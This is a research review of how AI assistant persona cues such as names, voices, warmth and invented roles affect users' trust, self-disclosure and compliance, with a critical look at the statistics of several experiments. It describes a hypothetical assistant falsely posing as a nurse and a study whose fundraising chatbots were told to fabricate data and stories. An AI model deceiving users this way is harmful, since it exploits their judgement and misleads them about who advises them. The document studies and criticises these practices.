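# Persona Cues in AI Assistants and Their Effects on Trust, Disclosure and Compliance

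## What persona cues are and why people respond to them

Many AI assistants have a persona, a character made up of a name, a voice, a look, a manner and sometimes a role or a life story. Since the early 1990s, researchers in psychology and communication have studied how people react to machines with humanlike features. Their work bears on whether a persona makes people trust an assistant more, tell it more and do more of what it recommends.

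Take an imaginary pharmacy chain that offers an assistant for questions about medicines, and suppose it builds two versions on the same underlying model. Both give the same advice about taking a painkiller alongside a blood-pressure tablet. They differ like this:

| Feature | Plain version | Character version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Medicines help" | "Maya" |
| Pronoun | "This service", or none | "I" |
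| Voice | None, text only | A soft synthetic voice |
| Gender | None | Female, from the name and voice |
| Picture | The chain's logo | A portrait of a woman in scrubs |
| Stated role | Information service | "Your pharmacy nurse" |
| Life story | None | Ten years on a hospital ward |
| Warmth | Gives the risk and the dose | Opens with sympathy about the pain |
| Timing | The answer appears at once | Moving dots for a few seconds first |

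Each row is a persona cue, a feature that a designer or an experimenter can vary separately. In practice, the cues tend to occur together. "Maya" already implies a gender, and "nurse" implies training, so a study that compares the two whole columns can show that the cues have a combined effect, but not which cue caused it. The role and the life story also differ from the other cues because they are false, as the assistant is not a nurse and has not spent ten years on a ward.

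The table describes the system, not how users perceive it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes humanlike design, the deliberate addition of cues such as names, faces and first-person wording, from anthropomorphism, the user's attribution of human traits to the system. Either can occur without the other. The "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, is the tendency to infer from fairly superficial wording that a program understands. Freire and colleagues think fluent language alone now invites this, because until recently only people produced it. If so, the plain version in the table has fewer cues than Maya but can still invite anthropomorphism, because it also converses.

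Developers set the cues in different places. The name, the portrait and the moving dots are fixed in ordinary interface code. The voice comes from speech-synthesis software, which usually offers a menu of voices. Role, life story and manner mostly come from written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can reinforce them by fine-tuning (further training on examples) or by selecting the training data. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, stress that these methods only steer a model. Its output is probabilistic, and its apparent personality can shift mid-conversation. Experimenters who instruct a model to be warm therefore cannot assume that only the warmth changed, because the advice may have changed too. Scripted replies avoid this problem but look less like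 the products people use.

### Trust, self-disclosure and compliance

In this report, self-reported trust is a person's answer on a questionnaire, while behavioural trust is shown when a person risks something of value on the system, such as money or a medical decision. Self-disclosure means revealing personal information to the system. Researchers can score it by amount, intimacy or, where they can check it, accuracy. Compliance means doing what the system asks or recommends, so researchers have to measure it by actions, such as swallowing a tablet, rather than stated intentions.

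A persona cue can affect trust, disclosure and compliance differently. Suppose a customer who drinks more than she would like to admit is asked how many units of alcohol she drinks per week. She may rate Maya as more trustworthy than the text box, yet tell the text box the true figure and Maya a lower one, because a nurse with a face seems like someone who could think less of her. Her compliance may not change at all if she would have followed the label on the packet in either case. This customer is invented, but the pattern has some support. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of work on chatbots, reports that people sometimes give more socially desirable and less honest answers when humanlike chatbots ask sensitive questions.

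How people rate an AI can also differ from how they treat it. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) brings together findings that people become less polite to AI as a conversation goes on, and do so faster than they do with other people, yet still judge polite systems more trustworthy. Researchers would therefore see a social relationship if they looked only at the questionnaire, but a user giving orders if they looked only at the transcripts.

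More trust is not good in itself. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews older research on trust in automation, which bases trust on what a system does, how it works and why someone built it. In that research, relying on a machine beyond its competence and ignoring one that works both count as failures. Most rows of the table give the customer no information about what the system does, how it works or why it exists. If Maya's portrait raises customers' trust while the advice stays the same, they have gained no new reason for that trust. The increase could still help if customers had been ignoring sound advice.

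### Persuasion and manipulation

Vonschallen and colleagues define persuasion as creating or changing emotions, thoughts or behaviour. This covers honest arguments, advertising jingles and confidence tricks, so critics of personas need a narrower term for what worries them. Philosophers often define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, whereas persuasion can also work by giving the person reasons.

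The main difficulty with this definition of manipulation is deciding when an influence bypasses judgment. A loose reading, which covers any influence people don't deliberate about, would include a doctor's calm tone and a legible typeface, while a strict reading, which covers only influence that leaves a person unable to reason, would exclude almost every persona. An influence can also offer reasons and exploit someone at the same time, as when a seller states only true facts but does so when the customer is most frightened and therefore judging poorly.

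Psychologists disagree about what cues do. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, one of the theories that Vonschallen and colleagues review, people who are motivated and able to think weigh the arguments, while others rely on surface cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Persona cues seem to be a clear example of such surface cues. A rival account, the Unimodel, holds that cues and arguments feed into the same reasoning and serve as the same general kind of evidence. On that account, "A nurse told me" is a good reason to believe something about medicines, and the problem with Maya is only that the reason is false.

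A partial fix is to ask whether the cue would still influence people once they learned how it works. This works well for the fake nurse, whose authority should disappear when the customer learns that she doesn't exist. But it works poorly for warmth and voice, because people may respond to a voice even when they know it is synthetic, as we would expect from the best-known theory in the field.

### Computers as social actors

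That theory, called "computers are social actors" (CASA), comes from Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their collaborators at Stanford University. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people apply the rules of human social life to machines automatically and without noticing. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain evolved no separate way of handling things that merely seem social. People can override this response with deliberate thought, but that takes effort, and they slip back into it when they are tired or busy.

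Reeves and Nass thought that people respond socially to objects while knowing that the response is inappropriate. Nass and Moon later called this response "mindless". Reeves and Nass distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a mistaken belief that an object is human and thought was rare.

Reeves and Nass took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. One finding, about politeness, was that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party asks the same thing. To test this with computers, Reeves and Nass brought 22 daily computer users into a laboratory. Each sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about American life, then a test, then the participant's results, and finally a statement that the computer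 had done a great job. Half of the participants rated the computer on that same machine, and the other half answered identical questions on a different computer across the room.

Participants gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives when they evaluated the computer on that same machine. Their ratings also varied less from person to person, as one would expect if people were adjusting their answers to be polite. Afterwards every participant denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Politeness to the programmer does not seem to explain the result, because no one reported thinking of a programmer, and the people who had used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so switching machines should not have changed their ratings. In a second experiment, a paper questionnaire replaced the other computer, with the same result. In a third, the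 tutoring came through a loudspeaker. The politeness gap appeared again, and Reeves and Nass remarked that voices had made the interaction no more social than text had.

In its original form, CASA implies that people already respond socially to a plain text screen, so adding a name and a voice should make little difference. The customer should be about as polite to "Medicines help" as to Maya. Even so, designers cite the theory as a reason to give assistants humanlike features.

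In their journal report of these experiments, Nass and colleagues list 30 people in the text study and another 30 in the voice study, each split across three conditions. With ten people per condition, the studies could detect only very large effects. In a review of *The Media Equation*, the computer scientist Paul Dourish accepted the results but doubted that they could support such a sweeping conclusion.

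*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reported a direct replication almost thirty years after the original study. It followed the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and the computer's text still used "this computer" and never "I". In the original, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The original figures give a d of roughly 1.5, compared with −0.03 in the replication. The difference in variability also disappeared. With 132 participants, the margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the replication rules out an effect close to the original's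 size but not a small one.

Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it is familiar. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly typed documents and e-mail, so a computer that praised itself was strange to them. Heyselaar also raises two other possibilities. The different computer model may have affected the results, or people used to networked devices may have assumed that the first machine had access to answers typed into the second, and so been polite in both rooms.

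The novelty account fits the data but is hard to falsify, because any social response can be explained by calling the technology new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* uses the account this way, arguing that CASA should hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The same paper mentions a softer revision of the theory, in which people apply scripts they have learned for dealing with media and no longer borrow those for dealing with humans. Testing these ideas requires measuring how used to the technology each participant is, since the technology's age is a poor substitute.

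### Stereotypes, presence and expectations

If people apply social rules to machines, they may also apply social prejudices, an effect we can call stereotype transfer. Its implication for design differs from that of plain CASA, because whether a cue helps or hurts would depend on the task. For example, a female voice would be more credible on subjects that people associate with women and less credible on others.

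Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested this with 40 participants and computers whose only gender cue was the voice. A tutor computer with a male or female voice taught facts about "love and relationships" and "computers and technology", and a second computer, also voiced, then praised the tutor. Participants showed all three stereotypes being tested. They found praise from a male voice more convincing, gave a male-voiced computer more credit for the praise it received, and rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology. In the debriefing, they called the idea of stereotyping a computer ludicrous. In an earlier paper, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) argued from an experiment with 48 people that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a dominant or submissive "personality",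 and that people responded to it as they would to a person with a similar personality.

Jones and Zellou more recently retested the voice result in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. They gave 85 American students an online "TutorBot" with commercial synthetic voices and found that the voice's gender had no effect on recall or on any rating. Accent, however, again changed opinions without changing performance. Students rated voices with a Castilian Spanish accent as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, but remembered the facts just as well. This suggests that people do apply stereotypes to machines, though not always the ones that researchers had in mind in 1997.

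The null result on gender takes a little care to interpret. If students applied the stereotype, the female voice would do better on relationships and worse on technology. Competence ratings leaned that way, but the interaction had a p-value of 0.11 and could easily be noise. The interaction estimate is less precise than the simple comparison between male and female voices because each student heard a given voice on only one of the two topics.

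Social presence is a feeling, whereas CASA describes an automatic reaction. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) defines it as the feeling of being there with a "real" person, and separates it from telepresence, the sense of being in a virtual place. The review collected 233 findings from 152 studies on what predicts social presence, and the predictors fall into qualities of the technology, the context and the individual's psychology. Applied to personas, the idea is that cues raise social presence, which in turn raises trust or compliance. A cue that doesn't change social presence should therefore have no effect on either.

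Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, looked for the chain directly. Forty participants heard five positive reviews of a book, either all in one synthetic voice or in five different ones. Those who heard five voices liked the book more, expected the public to like it more, and felt more strongly that speakers were present. Statistically, the feeling of presence accounted for the effect on opinion. But Lee and Nass varied only the voices and measured the feeling of presence, so something else that goes along with hearing several voices could be responsible. For example, five voices sound like five independent reviewers, whose agreement is a reason to think well of a book.

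Expectancy violations theory gives designers less encouragement to add cues than the theories covered so far, which all offer some grounds for adding cues that suit the task. It began with Judee Burgoon's work on personal distance and other norms of conversation, and *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* sets out its parts. People enter an exchange with expectations drawn from roles and social rules. When behaviour departs from those expectations, people pay closer attention, and their judgement depends on whether the departure was better or worse than expected. If the departure is ambiguous, they give the benefit of the doubt to someone they already regard as competent or attractive.

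Persona cues set expectations. A customer who meets "Maya, your pharmacy nurse" expects a nurse's knowledge and some memory of last week's conversation. If the assistant fails to recognise a common drug, it should lose more goodwill as Maya than it would as "Medicines help". *Expectancy Violations and Discontinuance Behavior in Live-Streaming Commerce* reports that a study of customer-service chatbots by Crolic and colleagues found this pattern. Humanlike features raised customers' expectations of what the chatbot could do, and violated expectations followed. Similarly, according to *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking*, people expect a robot that looks human to move like one, and find it eerie and cold when it moves mechanically. The theory also allows for a modest persona to gain goodwill by doing unexpectedly well.

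### Where the theories disagree

These ideas overlap enough that a result such as "people trusted the named assistant more" supports nearly all of them, so researchers need other results to tell them apart.

The explanations predict different effects of adding cues. In the original CASA account, a few cues are enough and more add little. If presence matters most, social responses should get stronger as cues are added. Lombard and Xu say that a large body of research does find this pattern, though they add that the quality of the cues needs more study. If expectations matter most, extra cues should be harmless or helpful while the system works well, but harmful once it fails. An experiment in which the assistant never makes a mistake cannot detect that harm, however many people take part.

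The explanations also differ on whether it matters that users know they are talking to an AI. Suppose the pharmacy adds an AI-identity notice, a statement to the user that the speaker is an AI. Reeves and Nass's participants knew they were using a computer, so on the CASA account the notice should change almost nothing. If people respond because they half believe that someone is there, the notice should weaken the response. In an older study, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people made more social effort for an interviewer labelled human than for one labelled a computer. This counts against the strong claim that media equal real life, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that people treat computers socially, only less so than they treat humans.

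According to CASA, everyone responds, including children and engineers. Under the leading theory of anthropomorphism, by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, people differ. As Fabes and colleagues summarise it, people see human qualities in a thing more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict what the thing will do, and when they lack company. If that is right, a persona could have a large effect on isolated users even when its average effect is close to zero, and a study that reports only the average would miss it. Lombard and Xu think the mindless and anthropomorphic explanations can be combined. They may be right, but the two explanations still lead to different predictions about who is most affected.

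An evolved reflex should not wear off over time, whereas a novelty effect should fade within weeks or months of use. Fabes and colleagues add a third possibility, which the Stanford experiments could not have examined because their computers kept nothing from one session to the next. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so after hundreds of conversations the person is responding to a system that those conversations helped to shape. The response might then grow with use, for reasons that have little to do with the name or voice the developer chose.

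## Laboratory experiments on names, humanlike wording and personality

Some of the strongest evidence that humanlike wording makes people do what a chatbot asks still comes from an experiment that predates chatbots built on large language models. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, recruited German participants through Facebook groups and had them ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire to help improve the chatbot. Clicking "yes" counted as compliance.

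Half of the design used a plain chatbot. In the other half, the chatbot greeted people, called itself Alex, wrote as "I", asked how they were and responded to what they told it. Some people in each half first received a smaller request, to rate the chat from one to five stars. This is the foot-in-the-door technique, which relies on people's wish to stay consistent: once they have agreed to something small, they find it harder to refuse something larger. These are the shares who agreed to the questionnaire:

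| | No small request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike wording | 84% | 95% |

Adam and colleagues describe people who met the humanlike version as almost four times as likely to comply. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences when most people agree anyway. In the first column, the odds of a "yes" rise from 1.7 to 1 to 5.3 to 1, but the share of people who agree rises by only a third, or 21 percentage points. The final analysis included 153 people, or about 38 per group if the groups were equal in size. With groups that size, the margin of error on the 21-point gap is about 19 points either way.

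The foot-in-the-door effect could come entirely from the exclusion of 22 people who declined the small request. Only people who received that request could be excluded this way, and someone who won't click on a star rating probably won't fill in a questionnaire either. If about 76 of the remaining participants had given a rating and about 66 of those then agreed to the questionnaire, counting the 22 as refusals would lower agreement from 86% to about 67%. That is below the roughly 74% among people who never got the small request.

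They don't explain the gap between 63% and 84%, but other choices might have widened it. Adam and colleagues removed 97 people who failed at least one check, and the checks served partly to confirm that people had noticed the chatbot's features. If this excluded users who overlooked Alex's small talk, the comparison overstates the wording's effect on ordinary users. The request also differed slightly, since Alex asked for help to improve itself and the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the interaction in general. The chat ended after the request whatever people clicked, so no one knows how many would have finished the questionnaire.

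The proposed explanation is social presence, which participants rated 1.26 points higher on a seven-point scale after the humanlike chat. Those who gave higher ratings agreed to the request more often. Once the statistical model included social presence, the remaining effect of the wording was no longer significant. But humanlike wording was still estimated to more than double the odds of agreeing, and a nonsignificant result in such a small sample doesn't show that there was no effect. Participants also rated social presence after answering the request, so agreeing to help might have led some of them to rate the chat as warmer.

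### A more humanlike chatbot, but no more trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The four researchers did the work at Google Research. Google sells chatbots, but they state that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

In an initial survey, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as at least somewhat humanlike and 75% as at least somewhat conscious. When people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. They mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Most of the 75% probably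 had no view about machine consciousness before they were asked about it.

These answers shaped the main experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries. It varied two bundles of cues separately, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

- **Design.** The humanlike setting had a local version of the name Alex, a human emoji as its icon, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machinelike setting had a robot emoji and fast, uniform, neutral replies.
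- **Sociability.** The high setting was warm and empathetic, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The low setting kept mostly to facts and tasks.

All participants knew they were talking to a language model. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, the design bundle alone raised ratings by 0.20, the sociability bundle alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. This fits the idea that responses grow as cues accumulate better than it fits the original CASA claim that a few cues are enough. However, humanlikeness ratings measure how people judge the system, rather than whether they respond to it socially. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change.

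People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). Some of that increase was built into the treatment, since the sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which invite replies. The chatbot also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and longer messages from each side seem to have encouraged longer messages from the other.

### The trust game and the equivalence test

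To measure behavioural trust, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a version of the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Each participant received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. For example, a participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot gets 120. If the chatbot returns 60, the participant finishes with 120 points, but if it returns nothing, the participant finishes with only 60. A participant therefore gains by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives.

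Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002, p = .97). A high p-value alone doesn't show that there is no difference, because a small, noisy study can produce one even when a real effect exists. An equivalence test instead assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. Researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, here a d of 0.20 in either direction, and test separately whether the data rule out an increase and a decrease at least that large.

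If the amounts people send have a standard deviation of 30 points, a d of 0.20 is six points and the observed difference is 0.06 points. With 600 people per version, the 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to the two tests at the usual 5% level, runs from about −2.8 to +2.9 points. This falls within the six-point limits, so the versions count as equivalent. With only 100 people per version, the same difference would have an interval of about −7 to +7 points, which extends beyond the limits, so the test would be inconclusive.

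The data passed this test for every pair of versions. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the results were 12 to 35 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. Self-reported trust did not rise in the pooled sample either. The proposed explanation is that trust depends on whether people think a system is competent and shares their goals, and neither judgement had changed.

This is good evidence against a general effect of friendly design on trust, but the game's instructions could have hidden an effect. They told players that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, which gives people a strong reason to send little, whatever the AI's name or manner. A persona might affect trust more where the system's motives are unclear, as they usually are when a company's assistant recommends a product.

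The four versions also differed only modestly. All ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, and none could claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. The experiment therefore compared mild and strong versions of an honest persona, and its results don't apply to false life stories like Maya's.

### Brazil and Japan

The effects differed between countries, though there is much less evidence for these differences than for the pooled averages. In Brazil, people who used more humanlike versions were keener to use the AI again, engaged more, were more likely to see it as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, the version with the humanlike design but low sociability made people less keen to use the AI again and less likely to see it as a friend, and it lowered their reported trust.

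Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had expected the reverse, if anything, because they thought Japanese traditions that attribute spirit to objects might make people there more open to humanlike AI. After seeing the results, they proposed that familiarity with humanlike machines raises expectations, so an imperfect imitation feels false. This explanation, known as expectancy violation, is plausible, but they didn't test it.

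Each country had about 100 people per version, enough to detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or larger. The country analysis produced 108 estimates (six outcomes × six countries × three comparisons). If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of those would still reach significance by chance. Because of an upload error, the researchers did not publicly register their plan for this experiment before collecting data, although they say they followed it and label the country comparisons as exploratory. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about individual countries. In their abstract, however, they present cultural dependence as a main finding and draw lessons for regulation from it.

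With only 100 people per version in each country, the equivalence test could fail even if a country showed no difference at all, so the strong null result applies to the pooled sample and not to Germany or India separately. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list other limits of the study, which used everyday topics, text without voice, a single model and one short session. They expect results could differ for medical or financial advice, or for people seeking support in a crisis.

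### Personality and charitable giving

Donation experiments test persuasion more directly, because the chatbot tries to get people to give money. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and UK chat for three minutes with a chatbot fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The fundraiser, again named Alex and built on GPT-4o, had one of eight personalities that combined three contrasts: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

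Giving did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07). If personality made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments. This result is much less informative than the trust game result. Genç and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects and ended up with about 45 people per personality, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

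People also did not always perceive the personality the experimenters intended. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised its level of authority. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. The finding that authority had no effect on giving is therefore weak evidence about what a convincingly authoritative chatbot would do.

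Participants who felt closer to the chatbot did donate more. They rated their closeness by choosing from seven pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping. Each step towards overlap went with about €1 more in donations, and closeness accounted for 19% of the variation in giving. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the chatbot's personality, not how close participants felt to it. Animal lovers might give more to any wildlife fundraiser and also feel closer to it, which would produce the correlation even if closeness had no effect on donations.

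People chose their donation before they rated closeness, so another possibility is that giving generously may have made them feel closer. To show that closeness causes giving, researchers would have to change closeness at random and find that donations change with it.

Genç and colleagues warn that chatbots could be used to manipulate people, and coin the term "affective dark patterns" for designs that work by changing people's feelings. Their main evidence is that people donated slightly more to pessimistic chatbots (p = .05), even though they trusted them less and felt worse after talking to them. They had predicted that optimistic chatbots would raise more. The effect may be real, but the study doesn't establish it. The difference explains about 1% of the variation in donations, and an experiment with about 180 people per group would miss a true effect of that size roughly half the time.

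Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimism put people in a bad mood and that people gave money to feel better. They offer this only as a possibility and say they never tested it. It also fits poorly with their data, in which people in a better mood gave more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. Pessimistic chatbots lowered mood by 1.85 points, so if that correlation were causal, pessimism should have reduced donations by almost a euro per person.

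All eight chatbots had instructions to fabricate realistic data and stories to suit their personality. This was their most clearly manipulative feature, since made-up evidence exploits a person's judgement under almost any definition. It might well have raised donations, but we can't tell because the experiment had no truthful chatbot for comparison. The warning is a reasonable hypothesis about what such systems could do, but the null result on personality neither supports nor refutes it.

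An earlier experiment, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing the effect of giving a bot a life story. Students believed they were chatting with an animal charity's bot, but a researcher in another room typed its replies from a script. One version had a robot avatar, called itself Benji and said it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. The other had no name, avatar or history. Students had a chance to win $10 in a raffle, and the bot asked how much of it they would donate.

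Benji raised no more money than the nameless bot, but a ceiling effect left little room for improvement. Of the 76 students in the analysis, 82% pledged the full $10, so only 14 across all conditions could have given more. Novozhilova and colleagues also report that students rated Benji less favourably than the nameless bot when both argued from statistics. However, the persona's coefficient is negative both for favourable ratings and for unconscious anthropomorphism, and they read the first as a decrease but the second as an increase, so the direction of at least one finding is in doubt.

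### Advice about money and public spending

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, varied a chatbot's name, picture and tone separately. Their 1,256 participants, mostly American, asked it for investment advice. The chatbot was called either "David" or "bot#156", had either a man's photo or a picture of a computer, and wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a detached, procedural one.

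The human name had no effect on how humanlike people found the chatbot, which averaged 3.86 with the name and 3.85 without it on a seven-point scale. The photo added 0.20 points and the friendly style 0.29. This suggests that the name "Alex" contributed little to the bundles in the other experiments, at least where it came without a voice or a strong hint of gender. No cue or combination of cues changed trust, whether Reani and colleagues asked about the chatbot's competence or about its warmth and goodwill.

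Even so, they conclude in their abstract that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. They base this on how humanlike people found the chatbot, regardless of which version they had used. People who found it more humanlike trusted it more, and people who trusted its competence saw less risk in its advice. Both are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and someone who is generally positive about AI would tend to give all of those answers. The simple correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk is in the opposite direction, with people who found the chatbot more humanlike rating the investment as slightly riskier (r = 0.10).

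The fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher on humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one. Among people who knew little about finance, where the estimated effect was strongest, each extra point of humanlikeness lowered perceived risk by 0.09 points through trust in the chatbot's competence. If the proposed chain holds, the humanlike name, photo and tone together would lower perceived risk for this group by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

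A warm manner can make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people read about an invented city where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version added greetings, praise for the question and emojis, and some versions explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies.

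The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal examples alone each weakened this effect. Combining them restored it, but not beyond the level of the plain version. These differences in style had no detectable effect on decisions. In every condition, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people defer to AI over experts, but no one heard the counterarguments from a person or read them on a page, so the arguments might have worked just as well without an assistant. Still, developers can't assume that removing an assistant's warmth makes it less persuasive.

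### Short sessions and small stakes

The experiments differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. The table gives the number of people on each side of the main comparison and the smallest effect that a study of that size would detect 80% of the time. The figures are approximate where group sizes are uneven or the outcome is yes or no.

| Experiment | People on each side | Smallest detectable effect (d) | What participants risked |
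|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | 76 | 0.45 | A few minutes of their time |
| Novozhilova and colleagues | 38 | 0.64 | Part of a possible $10 prize |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 600 | 0.16 | A cash bonus |
| Genç and colleagues (optimism or pessimism) | 180 | 0.30 | Nothing of their own |
| Reani and colleagues | 628 | 0.16 | Nothing |
| Yazan and colleagues | 203 | 0.28 | Nothing |

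The only experiment to find a clear increase in compliance had one of the smallest samples, excluded many participants and asked for very little. The two largest experiments found that humanlike design changed impressions but not trust. The results may differ because Adam and colleagues measured a favour to the chatbot itself. People may feel rude refusing to help "Alex" improve after it has made small talk and shown some sympathy, whereas sending it money in a game requires them to judge whether it will pay them back. If so, friendly wording would be good at getting feedback, ratings and perhaps personal details, but poor at getting people to take financial risks. No one has compared the two kinds of request in the same experiment.

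Psychological theory doesn't clearly support attributing the null results to the experiments' low stakes. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a name or a friendly tone should have its greatest effect in a casual chat with a small bonus, and less effect when people think carefully about a large sum. But serious decisions often come with fear or loneliness, and a patient waiting for test results may respond to warmth in a way that a paid participant talking about food does not. None of these experiments recruited people in that position. Adam and colleagues called for tests with real purchases and sign-ups, which would be closer to the sales and job decisions that field experiments measure.

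None of the six experiments varied whether the assistant made mistakes, so they can't test the prediction that a persona makes failure more costly. Each also measured responses to a single conversation, which can't show whether people would keep sending extra messages to the friendlier GPT-4o. If they did so for months, they would reveal far more about themselves than in one conversation, even if their trust in the assistant never increased.

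## Laboratory experiments on voice and gender

The experiments on names, wording and personality used written chats, but many people now talk to assistants aloud. Listeners hear a gender, an age and often an accent in a voice, even a synthetic one, so a voice carries several persona cues at once. They also have to follow a spoken answer at the speaker's pace, whereas they could skim a written one.

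### Adding speech to written answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested whether hearing a voice makes people trust a chatbot's answers more. They gave 2,165 American adults twenty set questions to ask about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Participants clicked a button for each one, watched a row of dots for a second and a half, then received a prewritten answer. Some only read the answer, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak it. The answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

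The rest of each answer was identical for everyone, so only the voice and the pronoun varied. Unlike users of current voice assistants, participants couldn't speak to the system or ask follow-up questions.

People who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. They did not rate it as more trustworthy overall or see less risk in relying on it. With about 43,000 accuracy ratings in the analysis, even a tiny difference could be statistically significant, so the p-value below 0.001 is a poor guide to the size of the voice's effect. Each person rated overall trustworthiness only once, which made a small effect on that measure harder to detect. No one had to act on an answer, so the experiment didn't measure compliance. The closest measure was how likely people said they were to check the answers elsewhere, and the voice made no clear difference to that.

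The people who heard the voice also saw the text, so they received every answer twice and may have spent longer on it. This could have made the answers seem more accurate even if the voice had sounded nothing like a person. A third group that heard an obviously mechanical voice would have helped to separate the effect of a humanlike voice from the effect of repetition and extra time.

Cohn and colleagues found that using "I" instead of "the system" had no effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed to people. They report in their abstract that "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky in one context, medication. For careers, "I" made answers seem less accurate and riskier. They speculate that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving a personal opinion on careers.

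The statistical method could explain part of this pattern. The analysis measured how far the effect of "I" on each subject differed from its average effect across all five subjects. Those differences must add up to zero, so a positive result for medication requires a negative result for at least one other subject, and the two results are not fully independent. A pharmacy that had its assistant say "I" because of the medication result would be relying on a single pattern that no one had predicted.

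### Voice quality and advertising

Marketing researchers have compared speech and text more directly. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) compared assistants that used voice, text or both. They proposed that voice could matter because it might seem more human and because it might take more mental effort to process. The extra effort could make an assistant more or less persuasive, since a listener who is struggling to keep up may judge an argument less critically or miss it altogether. They concluded that voice alone might not be enough to give an assistant a humanlike appeal.

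Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, suspected that earlier comparisons had produced mixed results because the synthetic speech varied in quality. They tested a voice whose prosody, its pattern of stress and intonation, fitted what the listener already knew. This voice gave people a more favourable attitude to the advertised brand than text did. They traced the effect statistically to people finding the agent more humanlike and its message more personal.

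However, fitted intonation also makes speech easier to understand. Stressing the new information in a sentence helps listeners find the point, so people may have liked the brand more partly because they could follow the case for it. Liking a brand also doesn't mean someone will buy it.

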